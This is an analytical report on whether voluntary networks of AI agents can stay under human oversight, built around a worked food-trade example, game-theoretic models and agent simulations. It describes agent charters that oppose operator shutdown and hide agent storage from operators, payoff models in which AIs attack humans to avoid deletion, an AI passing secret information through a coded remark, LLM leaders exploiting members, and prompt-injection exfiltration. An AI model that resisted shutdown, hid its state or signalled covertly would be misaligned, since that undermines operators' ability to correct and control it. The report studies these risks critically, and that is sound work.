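# Can a voluntary, self-governed network of AI agents stay safe as its members grow more capable?

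## What is a voluntary network of AI agents, and what would keeping it safe mean?

A voluntary network of AI agents is a group of AI systems, run by different people and organisations, whose members join by choice, may leave, and follow safety rules that they or their part of the network have set. No company, government or platform owner has the power to command every member. This arrangement is usually called polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities work within one domain and none ranks above all the others.

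An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, software around it carries out the step, such as sending an email, running a program or placing an order, and the result comes back to the model as input for planning the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the national government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other systems. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for what it does. A member is an agent that has joined the network, together with its operator if it has one.

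Suppose ten organisations in the fresh-food trade, including growers, hauliers and wholesalers, run three agents each. The thirty agents buy, sell, book lorries and settle invoices with one another. They download programs, such as one that compares freight prices, from a common tool store. Before a deal, they look up the other side in a common reputation record, to which members add a report after each transaction. The tool store and the reputation record are shared infrastructure, a term that also covers the registries and message channels that members rely on together. Capture would mean that a few members gained control of the store or the record and ran it for their own ends.

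The operators have sorted their agents into three groups, and each group sets its own local rules. In the buying group (twelve agents), a person must approve any order above 5,000 euros. In the transport group (ten agents), an agent may install any tool from the store without asking, as long as it logs the installation. The accounts group (eight agents) allows no outside tools and keeps customer data within the group. A common minimum also binds all thirty agents. Every agent registers under its operator's name, and operators tell one another about incidents. A grower that dislikes the arrangement can exit by withdrawing its agents from a group or from the whole network. The others can also expel a member, which is the harshest penalty a purely voluntary network has.

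### Who does the choosing

In the food network, the ten organisations chose to take part, and their agents were included as a result of that choice. In a stronger sense of "voluntary", the agents themselves decide whether to join, stay or leave. Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" and "negotiating" for patterns of output, without claiming understanding or intent. The same caution applies to saying that an agent "decides" to join or "accepts" an invitation, which need not imply that it has a mind.

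Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, make a similar distinction. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange interact in large numbers, follow common rules and serve rival owners, but they execute strategies that people wrote beforehand. Lee and colleagues therefore regard them as a society of the trading firms, and speak of a society of agents only where the agents make most of the decisions.

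Existing projects differ in whether their members are people or agents. The members of the .agent Community, which is campaigning for an internet domain for agents, are people who build or use them. It is hard to say whether the human or the agent has volunteered in Neuralia, a self-described "digital nation for AI agents", because a human gives their agent a written invitation to apply for citizenship if it accepts the constitution.

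The difference begins to matter for safety once a network protects its members against their own operators. Echo Libero, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model, presented a charter for a community called AI Nation on the web forum LessWrong and is its first signatory. The post carries the forum's notice against text written by language models. Any agent with a lasting identity may join if its operator knows about the membership, but the charter does not require the operator's consent. Each member has one vote and may leave at any time without sanctions. The community promises to publicly support any member whose rights are violated, and the first example the charter gives of a violation is "shutdown without cause".

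Free exit limits what the network can do to a member, while protection against shutdown limits what an operator can do to its own agent. Suppose that a wholesaler in the food network notices one of its agents placing strange orders late on a Friday, and wants to switch it off right away and investigate on Monday. Under a charter like AI Nation's, the other members could treat this as a shutdown without cause and side with the agent. They could only publicize their objection, since the charter includes no technical means of keeping an agent running. Even so, the operator would need a reason that the community will accept, although an off switch is most useful before anyone knows what is wrong.

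One serious argument for the charter's position, from Echo Libero, is that nobody can hold an agent accountable if it leaves no trace from one session to the next, and that reputations and kept promises need a lasting identity. That seems right, but it gives the agent no claim to go on running. Accountability requires a lasting record of who did what, and that record can outlive the agent.

World A's *Agent Charter* (2026), the founding text of another self-styled agent community, is more mixed. Citizens may stop taking part at any time, but their citizenship is permanent, and nobody may restrict or remove them without a governance process. The charter also forbids them to deceive "legitimate oversight", which is more than AI Nation's members promise, but this covers only oversight of World A's own systems, governance and capabilities. Another clause says that private storage is encrypted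 and visible only to the agent, so an operator could not inspect what its agent keeps there.

### Between a common framework and the open web

How much control anyone has over a group of agents depends first on the rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds both agents whenever any two meet.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. For example, an insurer whose agents pass claims to one another can inspect, change or stop any of them, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediator. Sellers whose pricing agents compete on Amazon's marketplace, for example, accept Amazon's rules. Each organisation still controls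 its own agents but depends on the shared framework for everything that passes between agents. Open environments have no central authority. An agent meets strangers, and its operator may be unable to tell who they belong to, what their instructions are, or even whether they are AI. Reid and colleagues recommend that operators treat every stranger in these environments as a possible adversary.

A voluntary network lies between the federated tier and the open one. Reid and colleagues discuss two ways for an operator to cope with an open environment. It can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or, under polycentric governance, it can keep a broadly capable agent, adopt voluntary standards, and deal with others that have adopted them too. The second option needs the agent to be able to connect to infrastructure it can trust, find peers that follow the same standards, and verify that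 they do. The infrastructure for this "is not widely established", according to the summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

The food network has some features of a federation: a common minimum agreed beforehand, a tool store and a reputation record. It resembles the open web in that nobody has final authority over all thirty agents, and a member that leaves can keep trading with outsiders without any common rule. Its place on the scale depends on details. If one company owned the tool store and could lock out any agent at will, the network would be close to a federation with a mediator, even if its founding document called it something else. If the common minimum shrank to an entry in a directory, the members would be little more than strangers to each other.

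### What exists so far

Many such agents already exist. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets anyone run an agent on their own computer or in the cloud and connect it to their email, files and accounts. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) dates its public release to November 2025. By May 2026, more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Governance by Design* (2026) reports an estimate, based on web traffic and downloads, of over two million monthly users in March. An OpenClaw agent can install new skills from a marketplace or rewrite its own code, so its abilities may be quite different a month after its operator enrolls it in a network. But OpenClaw's users have not agreed on common safety rules for how their agents deal with one another, and without shared rules, Lee and colleagues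 would not call these agents a society.

The AI Village is closer to a network. For over a year, the group Sage has run agents built on leading models in a shared environment, where they keep their memories from one project to the next. In March 2026 an organiser asked them to contact agents elsewhere and let them choose how. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) reports that within half an hour they had published files through which other agents could find them and registered themselves in several directories. A language model wrote that account, and the page warns of possible errors, but Reid and colleagues also describe the files and the registrations.

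*An Agent Found Me* (timetobuildbob, 2026), a blog written in the voice of an outside agent that the Village reached, describes such a contact file. It is a short text at a fixed web address that gives the agent's identity and a way to reach it, with no server or password behind it. The Village agents found at least 96 agents listed in the directories, but only about 30 per cent of them had a working address. Both readings of "voluntary" apply here, because a human set the goal of seeking contact and the agents picked the registries.

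Project NANDA, which Ramesh Raskar of MIT founded in 2025, is an attempt to build a proper directory of agents. *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (Raskar and Gorskikh, 2026) describes how it works. An operator fills in a form about an agent and publishes the resulting card to the NANDA Index. Another agent looks up the name, receives the card, and sends its message to a message box, which checks the sender and filters out bad requests before anything reaches the agent. A signed record called AgentFacts lists what the agent can do, what it may access and who built it. The signature lets others check the record but doesn't ensure that the agent behaves well. The software and the sign-up exist, but NandaTown, where the project tests how thousands of agents might trade or vote, is a simulator that by default uses a stand-in for the real index. *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web*,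 a technical description of the index, lists the mechanisms for identity, trust and federation as work still to do.

The other projects are mostly still plans. Mihaela van der Schaar's *The Agent Network* proposes a single worldwide market of agents with four layers, including a governance layer for settling disputes and monitoring compliance. AI Nation has a charter and a very small pilot, and the log in its *Distributed Artifact Registry* (2026) records invitations to three agents in April 2026 and one verified file. World A and Neuralia have websites and take registrations, but a charter is evidence of what its drafters intend, not of what happens when a member breaks it. Working agents, working contact files, a partly working directory and several written constitutions exist, but no network has yet joined all of these and upheld its common minimum against a member with something to gain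 by breaking it.

### Four tests of oversight

Judging whether such a network is safe requires a standard for human oversight. Oversight is adequate if people can see what the network does, trace it to someone responsible, stop it and correct it, all in time to matter. Suppose somebody slips an altered freight-price program into the food network's tool store, and the program secretly copies customers' orders to an outsider.

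Seeing what the agents do is already difficult. Each organisation has the logs of only its own three agents, and the leak may look harmless in any one of them. Outsiders know even less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty leading agents, found that most developers share little about safety or evaluations. Even a complete log doesn't help anyone who cannot follow it, so visibility also depends on the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between one member and the others or between the members and their overseers.

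Tracing means identifying the person or organisation accountable for the altered program. The food network registers every agent under an operator's name. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for agents, checks ownership through a human's account on X. A registered name may still be false. In identity flooding, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent members, so five favourable reports on the altered program could all come from its author.

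Someone then has to stop the program, which may be running in seven organisations, and each operator can switch off only its own agents. Reid and colleagues observe that in open environments no central party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across deployments. The ten operators could agree beforehand on who may close the tool store and how fast. Without such an agreement, they will have to coordinate a response while data is still leaking.

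Correcting means undoing the harm and removing its cause. Reid and colleagues point out that once data or a binding commitment has passed from one organisation to another, the sender cannot take it back alone, however good the monitoring. The sender needs the other organisation's cooperation, a contractual procedure or a court. All of these work at human speed, and agents can do much more business in the meantime.

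A network could pass all four tests for its own members and still harm outsiders. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the example of pricing agents that learn, without any instruction to collude, to match one another's increases instead of undercutting them. The organisations behind them profit at consumers' expense. In the food network, the hauliers' agents might settle on high freight rates in this way while every delivery arrived on time and every entry in the reputation record was favourable, so no member would have cause to complain. Safety for members, which covers fraud, data theft and sabotage among them, is therefore separate from safety for outsiders, such as the shoppers who pay more for vegetables. The hauliers' own staff could see the rates, trace them and change them within the hour, but they have little reason to, so someone outside the network needs to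 be able to inspect it and intervene for the shoppers' sake.

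## Why might voluntary cooperation keep such a network safe?

The reasons to expect a voluntary network could uphold its rules come from human institutions that restrain each other, villages that have managed shared land and water for generations, game theory, and a proposal to build agents with deliberate limits.

### Trade as a check on power

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future* by Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, starts from how societies cope with members who want different things. Philosophers have never settled what people ought to value, but strangers still trade because each side accepts only exchanges that leave it better off by its own standards. Large institutions are more capable than any individual and could oppress people, so societies set them against one another. James Madison and the other drafters of the US constitution gave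 each office limited powers and a reason to resist the others, rather than looking for rulers with the right goals. They accepted that government would be slower in order to avoid tyranny.

The chapter proposes letting AIs join this arrangement too. Nobody would then have to verify an agent's goals. An agent that seeks money or its own continued operation does no harm if it can get these things only by offering others something they choose to accept. In the food network, a haulier's agent might pursue only its owner's revenue. The growers can accept that as long as they can refuse its price and book another lorry.

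The prospect of putting one powerful and well-meaning AI in charge of everything is dangerous even if nobody ever builds it, because a country that expects a rival will soon control such a system has reason to strike first, and several countries have nuclear weapons. Thirty freight agents will not start a war, but if one office could command all of them, every member would likewise have reason to fight for control of that office.

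According to Foresight Institute, voluntary cooperation can keep such a network safe only if each participant is small compared with the rest. A small member needs the others to reach its goals, so it gains from upholding the rules, but a member almost as large as all the others combined may not.

Among humans this condition is easy to meet. A person has only one body, so anything big takes recruits, who can refuse or tell others. An agent can run as a thousand copies the same day if its operator pays for the computing, and none of the copies needs persuading. Defenders of the Madisonian approach reply that computing costs money, that copies doing different work may diverge and compete for the same customers, and that the other members, including AIs, don't want anyone to dominate them. But cost restrains a small grower more than a large wholesaler, and copies that share an operator and a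 goal are in practice one member. Resistance from the other members is more promising, but they have to notice the growth in time. Identity flooding would hide it, since three hundred copies registered under thirty company names would look like the agents of thirty separate companies.

### Shared resources without a ruler

The best evidence that groups can keep rules without a central authority comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for a long time with others that failed. In each case, whatever one user takes is gone for the others, and it is hard to keep anyone out.

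Suppose the ten organisations in the food network share a freight-price service that slows down as they use it more. A hundred queries an hour are worth 22 euros to the sender, less one euro for every hundred queries the members send in total that hour. If each organisation sends 110 an hour, a hundred queries are worth 11 euros and the network gains 121 euros an hour, the maximum possible. But if one organisation sends 200 while the others stay at 110, it earns about 20 euros instead of 12, and each of the other nine loses about one euro. If all ten reason this way, each ends up sending 200, a hundred queries are worth only 2 euros, and the network's total gain falls to 40 euros an hour, about a third of the maximum.

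Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker ran laboratory games of this kind with paid participants. Groups that could not communicate earned well under half of the possible gain. Groups that could talk repeatedly did much better, and those that also agreed on their own penalties came close to the maximum. Letting participants fine each other without letting them talk helped little, because the fines used up much of the gain. These results are encouraging for agents, which can exchange messages with almost no effort. But the experimenters recorded every choice correctly and collected every fine, and a voluntary network would have to do both itself.

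The long-lived communities in Ostrom's study had eight features in common, which she called design principles.

| Design principle | What it could mean in the food network |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A register lists all thirty agents and their operators |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The buying group sets its own limit for orders |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Growers and hauliers both vote on rules for the tool store |
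| Monitors are users or answer to users | Members appoint whoever checks new tools, and can replace them |
| Penalties start small and rise | A warning comes first, then a week without the tool store |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A named person rules on contested invoices within a day |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise | Regulators let the members write common rules |
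| Large systems consist of nested layers | Each group settles its own affairs, and all ten organisations settle the rest |

Some of this would be easier for agents than it was for villagers, since keeping a log of tool installations takes far less work than patrolling an irrigation canal. But the farmers and fishers Ostrom studied mostly knew one another and expected to stay for life, and nobody could return the next season under a new identity to escape a bad record. They were also roughly equal in ability, so a few neighbours could stand up to any one of them.

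Existing agent communities fall far short of her list. *Governance by Design* scores the network around OpenClaw against 64 functions that its author, Anbang Ruan, derives from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. It finds public evidence for at most 19 per cent of them, with a sensitivity range of 17 to 30 per cent. Most of what exists is technical infrastructure, and there is hardly any active governance. The percentage depends on Parsons's theory and on yes-or-no judgements from public documents, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figure. The result does not show that self-government fails, because OpenClaw's users never agreed to govern themselves. But Ruan warns against assuming that agents will comply voluntarily, and wants penalties that still work against members who try to evade them.

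### When trading pays better than attacking

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein ask how law could keep people and AIs from fighting when their goals conflict. Their model has two players, humans and AIs. The AIs can plan ahead and could win a fight, but can't be sure of it.

Under current law an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it whenever another system would be more useful. An AI with its own goal cannot reach it after being shut down, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. Salib and Goldstein define an attack as any attempt to stop the other side permanently, which includes humans shutting down or retraining AIs as well as AIs taking over. Each side can instead ignore the other. Each cell in the table lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

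| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. The exact figures are arbitrary, but the result depends on their order, which reflects an assumption that whoever strikes an unprepared opponent gains a great deal.

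Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be shut down would bring only a fragile peace. In the model, humans who may not delete an AI exploit it instead. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying, which is better than 1,000 from rebelling, and the humans keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack brings in 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it rebelling and keep more than 3,000 to benefit from exploiting it, which adds up to more than is available. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right as soon as it worked against their interests. AI Nation's promise to stand up for members against "shutdown without cause" is a right of this kind, so on this model it would do little to keep the peace, whatever its moral merits.

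Trade differs from such rights because it creates value for both sides. In the model, an exchange is worth 3 to each side if both keep their word. Without a court, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, which is a smaller version of the same dilemma. When a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do best by keeping the deal. For this to work, AIs would need the right to own property, so that they could keep what they earn, and the right to sue over damage, so that people could not threaten them instead of paying them. An attack ends all future trade, and after 1,667 exchanges at 3 each, a side that keeps the peace has earned more than the 5,000 it would have gained by attacking.

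Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means counting later gains for less than immediate ones, and suggest that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A player that sees more than a 0.06 per cent chance of the relationship ending at each exchange would therefore do better to attack, however many exchanges might follow. At one exchange a day, that limit is about a 20 per cent chance a year, and the chance of an operator replacing an agent's model may well be higher. Agents that trade thousands of times a day would easily meet the condition, as would partners whose trade keeps growing.

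Even with contracts, both sides may still attack. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. If long-run trade is worth 10,000 to each side, keeping the peace is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side will keep it is more than one in six. If trade is worth only just over 5,000, each side has to be almost certain that the other will keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs the rights early, before they are dangerous, as a sign of people's peaceful intentions.

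The cited evidence that commerce promotes peace comes from humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis randomly chosen to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Only the Israeli study was an experiment, and it measured votes, not violence. Neither is much evidence about trade between partners of very different ability.

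In a voluntary network the players would be individual members. A haulier with years of bookings ahead, for example, has a similar reason not to steal a customer list. But the contracts in the model need a court to enforce them. The operators in the food network can sue one another, whereas members of a community of agents without known owners would have nobody to sue.

### Bargains with a stronger partner

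Foresight Institute, like Salib and Goldstein, expects trade to continue even after AIs are better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. She hires the accountant anyway, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI might likewise pay people to look after its servers and spend its computing power on something it values more.

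Orangutans have abilities that humans lack, but this has not led humans to trade with them for their forests. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, not that it is better than taking. The argument also requires the stronger side to be short of something that the weaker side does not use up. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of computer chips has reason to hire people, but that one short of energy would do better to seize people's energy and let them starve. Foresight Institute replies that people never had a framework for dealing with animals by consent, and could create one for AIs in advance. That is a real difference, but the framework would still have to hold once the AIs no longer needed it.

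Even a lasting peace can leave the weaker side with little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that either side is equally likely to win and that destroys a fifth of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both gain by staying at peace and dividing the fifth that war would have destroyed. If one side would instead win nine times out of ten, it can expect 72 per cent from fighting and the other side 8 per cent. Peace is still better for both, but the weaker side's share could be anything from 8 to 28 per cent.

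Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that legal rights would give AIs less reason to deceive people. An AI whose owner may modify it at any time has reason to hide goals that the owner would dislike, and closer monitoring gives it reason to hide them better. If it could own property and pursue its goals openly, it would have less to hide. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips could buy them. Barnett would still keep some controls on AIs.

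A commenter on the post objected that an AI will look for ways around any rules people set. An AI allowed to own property can get more paperclips than one that isn't, and an AI that owns property and secretly starts a pandemic might get more still. Most people never consider such plans because they care about fitting in, but AIs may not care about that. Barnett replied by citing the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, which argues that rational opponents fight because bargaining fails, not just because they want different things. On this view, lawmakers could set rules under which most AIs do better by cooperating, though not an AI that wants to steal for its own sake. The commenter responded that a bargain over a pandemic would be extortion, and that whoever gives in once will face a higher demand later.

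Barnett's argument is stronger where others would probably detect the breach. Where a breach can stay secret, property gives an agent more means to commit it and no additional reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs comprehensive privacy, as well as any right to copy or improve themselves, because AIs could use privacy to develop new abilities unseen. World A's charter, by contrast, makes each agent's storage visible only to that agent.

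### Keeping every member limited

Builders could also ensure that no agent can do much harm on its own. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes dividing large tasks among agents with restricted abilities, permissions and budgets. It calls an agent bounded if such limits keep it from fully achieving a given set of goals, or from pursuing them without penalty. A calculator, for example, is bounded with respect to proving theorems, however good it is at arithmetic. Bounds can be hard, such as a fixed allowance of computing or a ban on outside communication, or soft, such as a charge for using resources.

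For example, no agent that can see private data and read untrusted material from the web should also be free to message anyone, because an attacker could hide an instruction in the material that makes the agent send out the data. The food network's accounts group avoids this by keeping customer data away from outside tools. Narrow jobs also make failures easier to trace. If an agent that may only compare freight prices starts reading invoices, something is wrong, whereas a general assistant might have a good reason to read them.

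Hyland and colleagues apply the same rule to the agent that assigns the work, since a coordinator that can see and do everything would itself be an all-powerful system. They suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates, having several coordinators check each other, and leaving decisions to humans where safety is at stake. This would help meet Foresight Institute's condition, because builders would keep each member small by design instead of trusting the market to do so.

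Bounded agents have less general ability for the same amount of computing, a trade-off that Hyland and colleagues think is well worthwhile. A haulier may not accept it if a competitor runs an unrestricted agent. The proposal works best where one designer sets every bound, but in a voluntary network each operator sets its own, and an OpenClaw agent can download new skills the next day. Bounded agents can also pass information to one another. If an accounts agent answers a routine question from a transport agent that has a corrupted tool, and the transport agent forwards the answer to a buying agent that writes to suppliers, the three together have a combination of capabilities that none of them was supposed to have. Hyland and colleagues list collusion, identity flooding, capture and the manipulation of reputations among the problems that these systems would inherit from human institutions.

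### What has to be true

These arguments share four premises, though not always openly. One is that no member gains more by force, including theft, sabotage and seizing the tool store, than by trade. Suppose that membership of the food network is worth 2,000 euros a month to a wholesaler that expects to stay for three years, or 72,000 euros in all. The wholesaler would lose money if it stole a customer list, sold it for 50,000 euros and lost its membership as a result. A wholesaler that plans to close in six months would come out ahead, because its remaining membership is worth only 12,000 euros. The economist Albert Hirschman described the right to leave as a way for members to discipline an organisation, but it also means that some members will have little future in the network to lose.

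Penalties must also outweigh the gains from a breach, even after allowing for the chance of not being caught. If the others have an even chance of catching the thief, the wholesaler with three years ahead of it risks an expected loss of only 36,000 euros, and the theft is profitable after all. To deter it, they would have to catch such a thief about seven times in ten. If the wholesaler could rejoin under another name, expulsion would set it back only by the time needed to build a new reputation. The mild first penalties Ostrom described worked among people who would meet again for decades, and a network whose members come and go can rely on them less.

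Consent protects only members who understand what they agree to. Foresight Institute hopes that AIs will be better at this than people, because two agents can publish their programs and check in advance how each will act. For example, an agent's program might release its half of a joint project only when the other half arrives. Agents that run on language models are harder to check, since the published program does not reveal how the model inside it will respond. Foresight Institute also describes a test in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. When asked for investment advice, it made a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human readers found no meaning in the remark, but another AI worked out the news from it.

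Salib and Goldstein would give AIs contract rights only once AIs can use them to their own benefit. They point out that courts usually refuse to enforce children's contracts because children would agree to foolish bargains. If the capability gap between AIs and people grows wide enough, people will need the same protection. Somebody would then have to decide which bargains are good for people, a decision that voluntary exchange was supposed to make unnecessary.

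Finally, outsiders whom the network harms need a say in it, because they are not party to its bargains. Under Ostrom's principles, the users of a resource get a say in how it is run, but the shoppers who pay for high freight rates do not use the tool store or the reputation record. Property rights for AIs might help, since a court can order an agent that owns something to pay damages. But no shopper would sue over a few extra cents on a bag of carrots, even if she could find out which agents had raised the price.

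## Whom does the right to leave protect, and from what?

AI Nation and World A both tell their members they may stop taking part at any time, and Foresight Institute's case for consent depends on each side being free to refuse. The standard work on this freedom, Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), is about people and firms. When an organisation is getting worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice.

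Competition between firms relies on exit, since a firm that keeps losing customers has to improve or close. Hirschman doubted that this was always enough. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts, he wondered why the Nigerian railways performed so badly despite competition from lorries. Businesses that shipped goods had the most reason to complain, but they had switched to lorries. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers cared little about the lost revenue, and the customers most likely to put pressure on them had gone.

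He saw a similar danger in American public schools. If the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, their departure may get administrators' attention, but losing their complaints probably does more harm than that attention does good. Washington Monthly quotes his remark that the people in charge of a "lazy monopoly" can even have an interest in giving a way out to critics who make them uncomfortable.

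Suppose the operator of the food network's tool store gets careless about checking new programs. The grower that cares most about security leaves first. It is now safe from bad tools, but the store has lost the member that kept asking for checks. The other members benefit from the grower leaving only if losing it hurts the operator.

### Why one departure matters less in a large group

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, calculate how much harm such a loss does. In their model, agents form groups to share a fixed cost, and each group has a leader that makes decisions for the other members. The leader can exploit a member by taking something from it, and the victim can leave only when the current term ends.

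For example, some hauliers in the food network might set up a booking desk that costs 1,000 euros a month, however many of them use it. One haulier's agent leads the group and decides who gets which job. Each of the others loses 600 euros a month by giving up control of its own bookings. Compared with paying for a desk alone, sharing it between two saves a member 500 euros a month, less than it loses, but sharing it among three saves 667 euros. A group therefore needs at least three agents to be worth joining.

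The leader could take 400 euros a month from another haulier by giving itself jobs that should have gone to that haulier. Terms last five months, and each month there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole arrangement ends, so the leader can expect to gain about 1,960 euros before the victim leaves. After that, the leader pays a larger share of the desk's cost. In a group of three, its share rises by 167 euros a month, or about 15,850 euros over the expected life of the arrangement. In a group of seven, its share rises by only 24 euros a month, or about 2,260 euros in total, which is still more than it gained. The leader profits in a group of eight, where the total extra cost is about 1,700 euros, and in a group of thirty that cost falls to 109 euros.

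A leader has no reason to exploit anyone as long as

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

The table gives each symbol's meaning and the value Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used in their simulations. The values for the booking desk are the same, where one unit is 1,000 euros and one round is a month.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of agents in the group, including the leader | varies |
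| κ | Cost that the group shares in each round | 1 |
| ℓ | Cost to a member, per round, of giving up control | 0.6 |
| d | Leader's gain, per round, from exploiting one member (and the victim's loss) | 0.4 |
| δ | Chance that the arrangement continues after each round | 0.99 |
| L | Number of rounds in a term, after which members can leave | 5 |
| α | Chance that an exploited member notices and leaves | 1 |

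With these values, the right-hand side is 48.5, so the maximum size is seven agents (7 × 6 = 42, whereas 8 × 7 = 56). The loss from giving up control, ℓ, affects only the minimum size, κ/(κ − ℓ), which is 2.5 here, so a group needs at least three agents. Groups of three to seven are therefore both worth joining and safe from their leaders.

The left-hand side comes from the shared cost. When one agent leaves, the leader's share rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), a difference of κ/(m(m − 1)). If a group doubles in size, a single departure raises the leader's share by only about a quarter as much, while the leader can still take the same amount from each member.

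Long terms lower the limit. If members could leave every month, a group of sixteen would still be safe, but if they had to wait twenty months, the limit would be three. Poor detection also lowers the limit. If only half of the victims noticed and left, it would be five.

The limit also falls as d, the leader's gain from exploitation, rises. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate it for values of d up to 1, where the largest safe group has four agents. The figures for higher values are this report's own calculations using their formula. At d = 2, which means 2,000 euros a month from one haulier, the right-hand side is 9.7 and the limit is three. At d = 4, the right-hand side is 4.9 and the limit is two, which is below the minimum worth joining. When d is above about 3.2, no group is both worth joining and safe. A leader that handles payments or customer lists could well have that much to gain.

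This is an argument for many small groups instead of one large one. Thirty agents with the values in the table would need five to ten groups. The food network has only three, with twelve, ten and eight agents, so all three would be too large.

A larger group can still treat its members well, but the threat of losing one member will not restrain its leader. Audits or courts might, and so might the threat of members leaving together. By the same arithmetic, twelve members of a group of thirty would have to leave at once to make exploiting one member unprofitable. The victim would have to tell the others what had happened and persuade them to leave, which is voice in Hirschman's sense.

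### What thirty agents did with the right to leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also had language models play this game. They ran ten simulations with thirty agents each, all using GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two GPT-6 models in the study. Five runs began with one leader in charge of everyone, and five with all the agents on their own. Each run lasted twenty terms of five rounds each. Between terms, agents could volunteer to lead, change groups or be on their own. The rules removed every exploited member from its group at the end of the term, but that member might later get the chance to return.

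In 117 of the 200 terms, at least two groups of three to seven agents existed side by side. Even when one leader began with all the power, authority soon split up. But the groups did not last. Agents crowded into large groups, some with as many as fourteen members, to save on the shared cost. Leaders then exploited them, the victims left, and new groups formed. After the first term, members were exploited 53 per cent of the time in the runs that began with one leader and 42 per cent of the time in the others.

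Leaders also kept almost everything that the agents gained by forming groups instead of acting alone. They took 91.9 per cent of the gains in runs that began with independent agents and 104.4 per cent in runs that began with a single leader, so in the latter the other members ended up slightly worse off than if they had never joined anyone.

Every victim left, but this did little to protect the members. The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member that leaves, whereas leaders in the simulations could attract new members or win back old ones. Some leaders mentioned this in their written explanations of decisions to exploit someone. A leader loses less from each departure when there are many newcomers, so a popular network may protect its members less than a small one that struggles to recruit.

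The researchers also gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, 1,988 situations in which a Luna agent had decided whether to exploit anyone, with the same information and options. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8 per cent of them, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna, although the two were almost equally willing to become leaders. In the 440 situations where only Sol chose exploitation, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher costs after members left, while Sol's were mostly about other members taking their place. Sol's forecast that those who left would be replaced was reasonable, given how the game worked. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues caution that the reason a model gives may not be what caused its decision.

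The comparison covers only two models from one family. Sol only judged situations that Luna agents had created, so nobody knows whether a group of Sol agents would have gone back to exploitative leaders as readily. The game is also highly simplified. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own payoff, and the prompts called exploitation "alternative treatment", a phrase that gives little hint of wrongdoing. Operators who told their agents to deal fairly might see less exploitation. Because the rules forced victims out, the simulations also don't show how often agents would leave a bad leader by choice.

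### Leaving to escape a safety rule

Leaving can protect a member from its leader, but it also frees the member from rules that protect other people. A member will stay only if membership, including the burden of following the rules, is worth at least as much to it as life outside.

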